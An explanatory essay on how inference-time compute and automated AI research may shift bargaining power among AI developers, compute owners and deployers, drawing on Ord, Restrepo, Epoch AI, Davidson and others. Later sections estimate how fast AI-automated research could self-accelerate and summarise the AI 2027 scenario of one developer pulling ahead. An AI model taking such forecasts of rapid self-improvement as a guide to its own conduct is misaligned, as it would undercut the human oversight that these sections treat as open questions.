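# How inference compute and automated AI research change the balance between AI developers, compute owners and deployers

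## The actors, the two changes and the meaning of leverage

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build AI models, supply what goes into them or use them. Most of the argument about power in this network concerns three roles. *Developers* train the most capable models, known as frontier models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known developers. *Compute owners* own the AI chips and data centres that provide the computing power ("compute") to run those models, whether they use the machines themselves or rent them out. *Deployers* are firms and public bodies that use a model in their own products or operations.

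Two changes have unsettled the relations between AI developers, compute owners and deployers. Developers can now get better answers from a finished model by using more computing power each time it runs. AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Both changes affect how much each group depends on the others, but the direction isn't obvious. A developer that wants far more chips may be in a strong position because it has something worth running, or in a weak one because somebody else owns the chips.

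### What each actor needs from the others

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to withhold than the other technical inputs. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can refuse access to them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and therefore hard to keep from anyone.

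Developers need those chips in enormous numbers, and some of the largest rent them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Compute owners need customers who will pay for the machines, and they do better if they can also sell a good model. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), draws on internal documents that the FTC used its legal powers to obtain. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google had with Anthropic. The report says the cloud companies got equity, a share of revenue, access to some of the developers' core technology, and data on how the models performed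 and sold. The developers got discounted compute and access to the cloud companies' customers, and they promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The documents run only to September 2024, so they don't show current terms, but they do show what each side wanted.

Deployers contribute data and expertise, as well as money, to get the models they want. They often have a general model fine-tuned, which means trained a little further on narrower material. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this as joint production, in which the developer supplies the model and the computing power for the tuning, while the deployer supplies specialist data and knowledge of what a good answer looks like in its trade. Its example is two firms that tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data. Deployers also depend on compute owners, sometimes without dealing with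 a developer at all. The FTC reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, built a voice assistant on models it accessed through Amazon's cloud.

Chipmakers supply the compute owners. Nvidia designs most of the chips that come up in these discussions, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

Developer, compute owner and deployer are roles, and one company can fill several. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, trains frontier models, rents compute to other developers and builds AI into its search engine. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models while selling compute to competing developers. SpaceX trains models in its AI division and, according to Epoch AI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. So a forecast that "compute owners" will win is partly a forecast about companies that are also developers. But a developer that belongs to a compute owner doesn't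 necessarily get all of its compute. Google DeepMind, for example, has to share Google's machines with cloud customers and Google's other products.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration in different parts of the AI industry with a standard index, using business ties extracted from more than 13,000 public documents. In chips and compute, the ties were as concentrated as if they were split equally among about 18 companies, although 740 companies appear in the data. For models, the equivalent figure was about 28, out of 1,204 companies. These results are suggestive at best, because the search started from 36 model providers and the index counts publicly reported relationships, so a $10 billion contract can weigh the same as a small pilot project. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

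### Training, inference and where the extra compute goes

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the life of a model into pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text across a vast body of writing. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs so that the model produces them more often. In deployment, people use the model. Running a trained model is called *inference*, and inference compute is the computing power needed to do it.

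For several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's results showed that scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and also, without further training, with the computation used to answer each question.

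*Inference at deployment* is inference compute used to answer users' requests. A developer pays for pre-training once per model, regardless of how many customers use it, but pays for inference with every answer. The amount of compute can also vary with the task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more for a hard mathematics problem than for a simpler, more intuitive one.

Developers do *inference during training* internally. Their engineers run the existing model at length, keep the good results and train a better model on them. The clearest case is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which started with a neural network that guessed good moves for a given position. A search procedure ran this network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced much stronger play but used much more compute. After 25,000 such games, DeepMind trained the network to predict directly the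 moves that the network and the search had chosen together. This step is called *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's ability. The improved network then guided a new round of search, and the cycle repeated.

Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. After 40 days, the network could play at a professional level with the search switched off. In effect, it had learned to choose strong moves with far less compute than the search had needed.

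It is much less clear that this works for language models. Every game of Go has a winner, which gives the training a reliable target. Mathematics and programming are similar because a computer can often check the answer, but an essay or a business plan is harder to score. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1. He also says that, as of October 2025, developers had not been seen to make the full repeated cycle work with language models.

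The balance between the actors depends partly on whether the extra computation is used at deployment or during training. A buyer with enough money can purchase more inference at deployment, and whoever owns the chips collects the rent. When inference is used during training, the developer still has to pay for the chips, but the gains become part of the next model, which the developer owns.

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half for serving users. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and a smaller part to final training runs. This *experiment compute*, used to test ideas before committing to a large training run, becomes important once AI does the research.

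### What it means to automate AI research

AI researchers read earlier work, propose a change to a model or its training, write the code, run a test, work out why it failed and decide what to try next. *AI research automation* means using AI systems to do some or all of this work. An engineer who asks a model to write and debug a training script is automating a small part of it. A fully automated system would choose the questions, run the experiments and judge the results with nobody directing it.

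Automated AI research overlaps with inference during training, since in both cases the developer runs models internally. But inference during training produces examples or feedback for the next model to learn from, while automated research produces work that a human colleague might have done, such as a better algorithm or repaired code.

Automating AI research could make developers more or less dependent on compute owners. Skilled people are scarce, and Sastry and colleagues list them among the inputs to AI development. A developer that automates part of their work depends less on hiring and more on chips, which it needs both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. That favours compute owners. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and if better AI keeps finding better algorithms (the "software feedback loop"), a developer might pull ahead using the chips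 it already has.

### What leverage means

*Leverage* is what an actor can obtain from others because they would be worse off without that actor. How much worse off depends on what the actor provides and on what the others would do instead. If a cloud company supplies half of a developer's chips and three rivals have idle machines at the same price, losing that company would disrupt the developer's work for a few weeks. If nobody has idle machines, the loss could prevent the developer from building its next model.

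Economic models of bargaining use the same idea. In one version of the model in *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025), a buyer negotiates with its best supplier but can still turn to the second best, and the value of that fallback sets the least the buyer will accept. Fallbacks can be worth less than they look, though. The FTC notes that software written for one kind of AI chip does not necessarily run on another, and contracts can tie a developer to one cloud. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a similar problem for deployers, in which model providers that bundle in their own tools can lock in the businesses that build on them.

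The compute owner has a fallback too. According to the FTC's summary of one cloud company's internal papers, the company considered the money at risk in its partnership limited because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if the developer ran out of funds. Threatening to leave gives a developer little leverage over an owner with other customers waiting, but more over one with idle data centres and a large debt.

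An actor's size is a poor guide to its leverage. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each, a third holds 2, and governing takes at least 50. No party can govern alone but any two can govern together, so the party with 2 seats is in as strong a position as the others.

That example uses the *Shapley value*. If the actors join a project one at a time, each is credited with what it adds when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

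Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project is worth 100 and needs one developer and the chips of either of two compute owners, A or B. The three actors can join in six different orders. In each order, the actor who completes the project by joining is credited with the whole 100.

| Order of joining | Who completes the project if one owner is enough | Who completes it if both owners are necessary |
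|---|---|---|
| Developer, A, B | A | B |
| Developer, B, A | B | A |
| A, developer, B | Developer | B |
| B, developer, A | Developer | A |
| A, B, developer | Developer | Developer |
| B, A, developer | Developer | Developer |

If one owner is enough, the developer completes the project in four of the six orders and gets about 67, while each owner completes it in one and gets about 17. If chips become so scarce that the project needs both owners' capacity, each of the three actors is last, and decisive, in two orders and gets about 33. The owners' joint share rises from one third to two thirds because the developer can no longer do without either of them, even though the project is worth no more than before and the developer's model is no worse.

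Adding a second developer with an equally good model to the case with spare capacity cuts the original developer's share from 67 to 25. By the same arithmetic, the other three actors also get 25 each.

These figures are not price predictions. The method pays actors that the final deal leaves out, which *Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks* (2013) calls "clearly an undesirable property". With spare capacity, real owners might undercut each other until the developer kept nearly everything. The result also depends on how many separate parties there are. If A and B merged, they would get 50 in both cases, because the merger would remove the developer's alternative just as the shortage does. Still, the Shapley value has had some success with real supply chains. *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019) cites research in which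 the Shapley value could explain the terms of Russia's gas contracts with Ukraine and Belarus around 2002–2003, while two competing measures could not.

Ordinary leverage gets an actor better terms. *Decisive leverage* is leverage so large that the other actors can neither refuse the holder's terms nor catch up. An actor could take most of the industry's profit and still not have decisive leverage.

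### Four forecasts

There are four main forecasts about where leverage will go:

- Compute owners gain most, because more capability per answer means more rented computing power per answer, a shift from which Ord derives several predictions about the industry.
- The developer with the best self-improving model pulls ahead, because it can turn a lead in AI into faster research and so into a longer lead.
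- Wide use across the economy decides, because the large gains come from putting good models to work in many places, and owning the very best model matters less.
- Leverage spreads to chipmakers and industry, because both changes run up against physical goods that take years to produce and that few firms know how to make.

The forecasts differ on questions of fact. One is how much extra inference compute improves capability, and on which tasks. If the gains run out early, compute owners lose much of their advantage. Another is whether AI research can speed up without more chips. If good ideas still need large experiments to test them, a developer with an automated laboratory still has to rent compute like any other customer. The argument that developers gain leverage also requires that rivals can't soon match a leading model, by distilling it or by other means, since a model that is nearly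 as good gives everyone else an alternative.

Control of the chips also matters, because a developer with its own data centres, or with long contracts at several clouds, is much harder for compute owners to pressure. Electricity matters too, because a compute owner can't rent out chips that it can't connect to the grid. Developers may keep their best models for their own use, which would leave deployers with only the models that developers chose to sell.

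## The case that owners of computing power will gain most

The most careful reasoning behind this forecast comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, although he doesn't quite make the forecast himself. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which he published in February 2025 and revised that October, is mainly about how governments can oversee AI. But if getting better work from AI means running it for longer, somebody has to pay for the improvement at every use, and much of that money goes to whoever owns the chips.

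### Paying for ability at every use

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compared pre-training to an employee's education, which improves every report they write afterwards, and inference to the time they are given to write one report.

Developers train a frontier model on a vast number of chips, and once training ends they can use the same chips to run it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has estimated that this would be enough to run "millions" of copies at once. If a developer could run one million copies, and its next big improvement came from using 100 times more inference on every task, the same chips could run only 10,000 copies at the original speed, or all million copies 100 times more slowly. Either way, on launch day the model could do only 1% as many tasks as it could have if the improvement had come from pre-training.

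The real gap is probably smaller than that, because a model with more pre-training also takes more compute to run. Ord's February version gives a rule of thumb that 10 times more inference is worth about 5 times more pre-training, so 100 times more inference would match about 25 times more. Under the usual recipe, a developer with 25 times more training compute builds a model 5 times bigger and trains it on 5 times more data, so each answer takes about 5 times as much compute. By this arithmetic, the original chips could run 200,000 copies of the pre-trained model and 10,000 of the one that relies on inference, which is still a large gap, at twentyfold.

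By the same reasoning, the first human-level AI would be expensive to run. In the interview, Ord supposes that an AI system needs 10,000 times more compute than GPT-4 to transform society. The system might cost $1 an hour to run if the extra compute goes into pre-training, but it would cost $10,000 an hour if the compute goes into inference, and very few employers would want it at that price.

Ord expects the price to fall in steps, with new groups of buyers coming in at each step, but he also thinks the fall must stop somewhere and that nobody knows where. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability drops fast, and that Ord has little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Both could be right, since the newest abilities can stay expensive while last year's become cheap. How much compute owners gain then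 depends on whether customers keep paying for the newest abilities or settle for last year's. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord has since raised the related question of what it costs to have AI agents do longer and longer tasks.

### What a model is worth without chips

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so developers guard the weights.

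Suppose thieves steal the weights in the example above and have 1% as many chips as the developer. They could run 10,000 copies if the model's ability came from pre-training, but only 100 if it takes 100 times more inference per task. The theft saves them the cost of training, but they still have to pay for every answer. At the scale of today's leading services, those answers would cost far more than the training did. The stolen weights also lose value as training gets cheaper. According to Ord's February version, the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year.

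In October Ord softened this claim to say that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights, and added an exception for thieves who need only a few answers. Somebody looking for help with a biological weapon might have only a few dozen questions and could afford a great deal of inference on each. Inference scaling increases the risk of that kind of misuse because it makes more models good enough to help.

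Someone who legally downloads an open-weight model still has to supply the compute to run it, much as a thief who stole the weights would. Ord calls this "bring your own compute". Under the old pattern, a company such as Meta spent heavily on training and gave the result away, so users got the benefit of that computation for free. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, said that a free model is nearly free if 99% of the compute goes into training, but if 99% goes into using the model, the company that released the weights has given away only the other 1%.

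This makes open-weight models less useful to people without chips, but it can make them more useful to people with plenty. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on general-purpose models, yet it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. In the interview, Ord considered the possibility that open-weight models could become more useful to people with plenty of chips. He wasn't sure how much it mattered, since anyone with that much compute could perhaps have trained their own model.

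Open-weight models considerably strengthen a compute owner's bargaining position, because they give it another way to earn money from its chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). An owner can download the weights of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, run it with free software, and sell the answers through an online marketplace. Dylan Patel says this already brings in more than the chips cost to rent. If an owner and a developer fall out, the owner can therefore keep its machines in use, while the developer still needs machines from someone. In the example, the developer now needs 100 times more of them to serve the same customers.

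### Who can afford the better answers

When a model's ability came almost entirely from pre-training, rich and poor users got much the same AI. Ord compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president can't buy a better Coke than anyone else. This rough equality ended when OpenAI began charging ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, took the idea further in 2026. He predicted that companies would stop looking for cheap inference and buy as much AI capability as they could, so that "balance sheets become a moat" and the firms with the most money or the cheapest credit would pull ahead of their competitors. As an investor in technology companies, he would benefit if capital decided which firms succeed. His prediction also concerns buyers of AI as much as owners of chips. A bank with a large AI budget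 would gain an advantage over other banks even if it rented every chip it used.

Compute owners gain from this only if enough customers buy the expensive versions. Ord's test is whether at least a tenth of customers move up at each tenfold increase in price. If fewer do, each new tier brings in less than the one before, and there isn't enough money for more chips. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers paying $20 a month, or $20,000 in total, and then offers a better version at $200. If a fifth of them take it, they pay $40,000 between them. If a twentieth take it, they pay $10,000 and, assuming that compute use is proportional to price, use about half as much compute as the original thousand did. Ord doesn't claim to know whether enough customers will move up.

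### From cheap copies to expensive answers

Inference scaling also changes the kind of business that developers run. A company that makes a word processor has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, because it pays programmers to write the software once and can then supply another customer for almost nothing. Firms like this try to sign up as many customers as they can, and a few big ones usually end up with the market. A company that makes hammers also pays for design, but it spends most of its money on the steel and labour for each hammer it sells. Ord thinks AI may become more like the hammer business, with more of the cost coming from serving each customer.

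His appendix has the arithmetic. Leaving out post-training, the compute that a model uses over its life is roughly

*ND* + *dNI*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, *d* is the number of questions people ask, and *I* is the number of tokens the model produces per answer. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are *N* = 10¹², *D* = 10¹³ and *I* = 10³. Training then takes 10²⁵ units of compute and each answer takes 10¹⁵, so ten billion answers use as much as the training did.

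In one example, a developer answers 100 billion questions and uses ten times as much compute on answers as on training. If it then uses 100 times as much inference per answer, its total compute rises about ninetyfold. But someone with 1,000 hard questions can use 100 times as much inference on each and still need only a hundred-thousandth of the training compute, which is why the thief with a few questions is an exception.

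Ord infers that smaller firms might find it easier to compete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 a year per customer to run. A developer with 100 million customers has to charge each of them $11 to cover its costs, and a developer with 10 million has to charge $101, so the smaller one can't compete. If running the model costs $100 per customer instead, the figures become $110 and $200. The smaller firm then has to charge less than twice the larger firm's price, instead of about nine times. It might survive if it has a cheaper source of chips or a speciality that customers will pay extra for.

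The same change could bring more owners into the compute business. Ord expects more companies to be able to supply inference, because chips that train a model together need to be near each other, whereas different data centres can serve different customers.

Compute can become more valuable while its ownership becomes less concentrated, and it is hard for an owner to gain leverage when many others sell the same thing. In the bargaining example above, each of two compute owners got about 17 out of 100 when either could do the job, and about 33 when the developer needed both. A hundredfold rise in demand helps owners if it makes chips scarce. If it mainly attracts new owners, a larger share of the world's AI spending goes to compute, but no single owner can dictate terms.

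In the interview, Wiblin said that if several developers sell models of about the same quality, the profit should go to the hardware companies, because they have the scarce resource. Ord agreed that this "sounds about right", and pointed out that one company dominates the most powerful chips. That company is Nvidia, which makes the chips. But a data centre owner that buys chips at Nvidia's price and competes with dozens of other data centres could keep very little of its revenue.

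### Claims that compute ownership will dominate

Others have gone further than Ord and argued that owning compute, or controlling it, will be what counts most. The most formal version comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. His model has two assumptions, which are that computers eventually become able to do every kind of work people do, and that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. Some kinds of work are what he calls bottlenecks, such as producing energy, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo proves that compute eventually does all of these (people may still work alongside it, and may keep some inessential jobs to themselves). In the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck, the economy's output comes to

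*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is all the compute in the economy, *H* is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Employers pay workers for the compute they save. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy, because *H* stays about the same while *Q* grows. When *Q* equals *H*, compute earns half of all income. When *Q* is 99 times *H*, it earns 99%. Restrepo concludes that most income will go to the owners of computing resources.

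Reaching that point could take a long time. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, and his lowest figure for the value of one person's work in the same units is 10¹⁵. At that figure, compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold just to equal the combined work of eight billion people.

More importantly, the model has no developers in it. Restrepo treats human-level AI as a recipe for turning compute into work, and assumes that anyone with compute can follow it. A developer that had the only good recipe could charge for it, but the model can't be used to estimate how much. So Restrepo has a strong argument that compute will gain at the expense of labour, but not that compute owners will gain at the expense of developers. He discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI developer, which gives him no obvious reason to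 overstate compute owners' gains.

Some foreign policy writers make the claim about countries. An article in Fortune (August 2026) argues that the AI race is about infrastructure more than models, and that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the data centres, cloud services, servers and undersea cables that AI depends on. According to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, the countries that host the data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, has also focused on compute in his work on the global balance of power, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!

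These writers don't sell chips, although Carnegie's paper does advocate that democracies out-build authoritarian states. But they mostly discuss control by governments rather than by owners. A government can block the export of a chip, or seize a data centre on its territory, without owning either, which gives it leverage over both compute owners and developers. It doesn't follow that a company with many data centres has leverage over anybody.

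In an essay from summer 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argues that as models get better, each chip can do more valuable work, so people will pay more to use it. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on a single H100, an older Nvidia chip, then at present salaries that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its rental price at the time. He thinks the supply of chips can't grow fast enough to prevent such a rise in the next few years. The price of renting chips at short notice had already risen by more than 40% since February, and Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, around twice the short-notice price. Epoch AI also expects a shortage to make frontier AI more expensive, though it describes its estimates of demand as highly uncertain.

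This argument doesn't fit very well with Ord's, because Ord has each task using more chips, while Dwarkesh Patel has each chip doing more work. If the software engineer needed 100 H100s instead of one, each chip would do $2,500 worth of engineering a year, but its owner could earn over $16,000 by renting it out at the existing price. Nobody would use the chips for that job. Compute owners therefore gain from AI using more compute only if the extra compute produces something that is worth more than it costs and that a cheaper model or a person couldn't produce for less.

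Dwarkesh Patel also notes that expensive chips can help developers. Suppose a good model needs 5 hours on a chip to finish a job and a worse one needs 10. If chip time costs $2 an hour, the better model saves its user $10, so its developer can charge up to $10 more for the job. At $20 an hour, it saves $100. When a chip shortage raises the price of chip time, the developer with the most efficient model can therefore charge more, and some of the gain from the shortage goes to developers instead of chip owners.

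How AI developers and compute owners split the revenue depends a lot on who has finished machines to rent out. According to Dylan Patel, compute usually rents for $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt (data centre capacity is often measured by the electricity it draws), while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. At a rent of $13 million, the owner gets about a quarter of that revenue. But SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. At $40 million, the owner would get 80%, and Anthropic would have to pay for its staff and all its training out of the rest.

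SpaceX could ask for so much because it had built the data centres before it had a customer. Most compute companies can't borrow the money to build until a developer signs a contract, so they have to agree on a price when they have nothing to sell and the developer can still go elsewhere. Dylan Patel thinks Meta is in the same strong position as SpaceX, because both can borrow against the rest of their business and use the chips themselves if nobody offers enough. He expects most other compute to rent for under $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

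His main forecast, however, is that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, mainly by renting it, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. This would be a very fast change, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's usable compute at the end of 2025. It would also leave most compute owners with two very large customers, which is worse for them than having many small ones, even if the rent is good. Dylan Patel expects the two developers to use a growing share of those chips for their own research, whose gains they keep, instead of for serving customers.

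Dylan Patel's firm earns its money by analysing the chip and data centre business, so it benefits from interest in a compute shortage regardless of which companies gain most. The interview also carried an advertisement from SpaceX's AI division. Even so, his forecast isn't especially flattering to compute owners. He predicts that a few rich companies will charge very high prices for machines they have already built, while many more ordinary owners will have to accept roughly what developers offer.

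## The case that the developer with the best self-improving model will pull ahead

A developer that rents every chip it uses could get ahead of everyone else if it learned to do far more with each chip. This forecast depends on the software feedback loop, in which better AI keeps finding better ways to build AI. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more or better chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model.

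### When progress speeds itself up

Better AI gets more research done, but later improvements take more research because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate these two effects with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs write them in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the arithmetic implies endless doublings within eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers, it takes three months, the third takes four and a half on the same pattern, and progress slows even though more AIs are working.

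Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If *r* is 0.7, for example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before.

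Suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months, the number of chips never changes and nothing else slows the research. Suppose also that a rival follows the same path six months later and copies nothing from the leader. The table shows how long the leader takes to complete ten doublings, which make its software about 1,000 times as efficient, and how many times more efficient its software is than the rival's.

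| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Leader's advantage when the rival starts | Leader's advantage after its tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 19 months | 4.4 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 30 months | 4 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 74 months | 3.6 times | 1.3 times |

The rival is always six months behind, but how much this hurts it depends on *r*. If *r* is 1.2, the rival eventually needs 24 times as many chips as the leader to run the same number of AI researchers, and it would struggle to find a compute owner who could supply them. If *r* is 0.8, it needs only about 30% more, which it could probably rent.

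These figures assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research in the same time. Real research teams get in each other's way and have to share chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that doubling the AI workforce makes research only about 23% faster. Under that assumption, the ten doublings take about 26, 30 and 38 months, so *r* matters much less. At an *r* of 1.2, the leader's advantage grows from about 4 times to about 6 times, which is useful but not decisive.

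### How anyone arrives at a value for *r*

Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI systems doing research on their own. Eth and Davidson start with Epoch AI's estimates of how much software improved as the number of human researchers grew. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles.

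Efficiency figures leave out much of what has made AI more useful, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, and researchers might find fewer improvements if the number of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware at 30% to 60% if nobody deliberately slows it down.

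Davidson and Houlden arrive at a central estimate of 1.2 by making a series of adjustments to the same image recognition figure:

| Step | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains | 4 |
| The compute available for experiments stops growing | 3 |
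| Bigger machines no longer open up new sets of easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are much bigger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. The second row doubles the estimate based on small machine learning experiments and studies of how much productivity rises with ability. Without that doubling, the same calculation ends at about 0.6, and progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes all three rows of the earlier table. Tom Davidson co-wrote both papers, and both rely on the same data from Epoch AI, so their agreement adds little evidence.

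I'd be wrong to call 1.2 a measurement, then.

 It is an informed guess about a number that could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a developer with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would grow 900-fold, but research would speed up by less because compute for experiments stays the same. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall AI progress to go between 2 and 20 times as fast, and a simple economic model gives about 15 times for software alone. Davidson and Houlden choose a more cautious 8 times for software, with a range of 2 to 32. They think software has recently doubled about every three months by their measure, so at 8 times that pace the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days.

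Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten will. A "year of progress" means what developers have recently achieved in a year from better software and more compute together. They credit each with half, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress in one year to produce three years of AI progress.

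The initial speed-up could be enough to fulfil the 60% forecast, even if the feedback loop caused no further acceleration. If AI made software research eight times as fast and *r* were exactly 1, the pace would not increase further, but a year would still bring eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one requires software research to average 20 times its original speed, which usually takes sustained acceleration after the initial speed-up.

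A large initial jump also makes a short lead more valuable. At eight times the usual pace, a developer that automates its research six months before its rivals would make four years of ordinary software progress in those six months. It may not keep this advantage, since its rivals' research will also speed up once they automate it.

The leader also can't improve its software forever. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before it reached its limits. They base this on a comparison with human learning, which seems to take far less computation than AI training, and on a guess at how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. In their model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches its limits, so the leader would slow down first and its rivals would start to close the gap. They call the distance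 to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty" and note that two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, doubt that the acceleration would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Training new models also takes time, but Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, any number of runs fits into eight months. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model with this restriction and got almost the same results. Both versions leave out any pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe, which would slow progress. They also hold the number of chips constant, although developers would probably be adding more, which would speed it up.

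### AlphaGo Zero and language models

A model can also improve itself without new research ideas. AlphaGo Zero did this by repeating a cycle of search and distillation, a process called *iterated amplification and distillation*. Ord calculates that it went through this cycle about 1,160 times across 29 million games. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol.

In Go's Elo ratings, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one it loses. The best humans are rated in the low 3,000s. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so search still added more than 2,000 points. Each search in the program's three-day training run used 1,600 simulations, according to 2024 lecture notes from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. The developer kept what the network had learned, but anyone who wanted the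 strongest play still needed inference compute to run the search.

AlphaGo Zero improved very quickly through self-play and then plateaued, even though Go gives perfect feedback. DeepMind (2017) rated AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the program, at about 4,800 Elo, only a few hundred points below AlphaGo Zero's final rating.

Ord gives several reasons why the method may not work as well for language models. The gains could run out after a few rounds, each round could need a bigger model or take too long, and the engineering could take years. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model, yet Ord thinks performance improved little. This is a discouraging sign, though he calls the evidence inconclusive.

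Researchers have made progress on parts of the cycle. Eth and Davidson cite research in which language models improved by training on data they had generated themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a project in which its Claude models proposed and ran their own experiments on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The models recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The project automated research on a task with a clear score, but it didn't show that a language model can keep improving through hundreds of rounds of distillation. Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people.

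### From faster research to a lasting lead

The best-known account of a leading developer pulling ahead is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By mid-2027, according to a summary of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has automated most of its research and is making progress ten times as fast. It then builds an AI that is better at research than any human.

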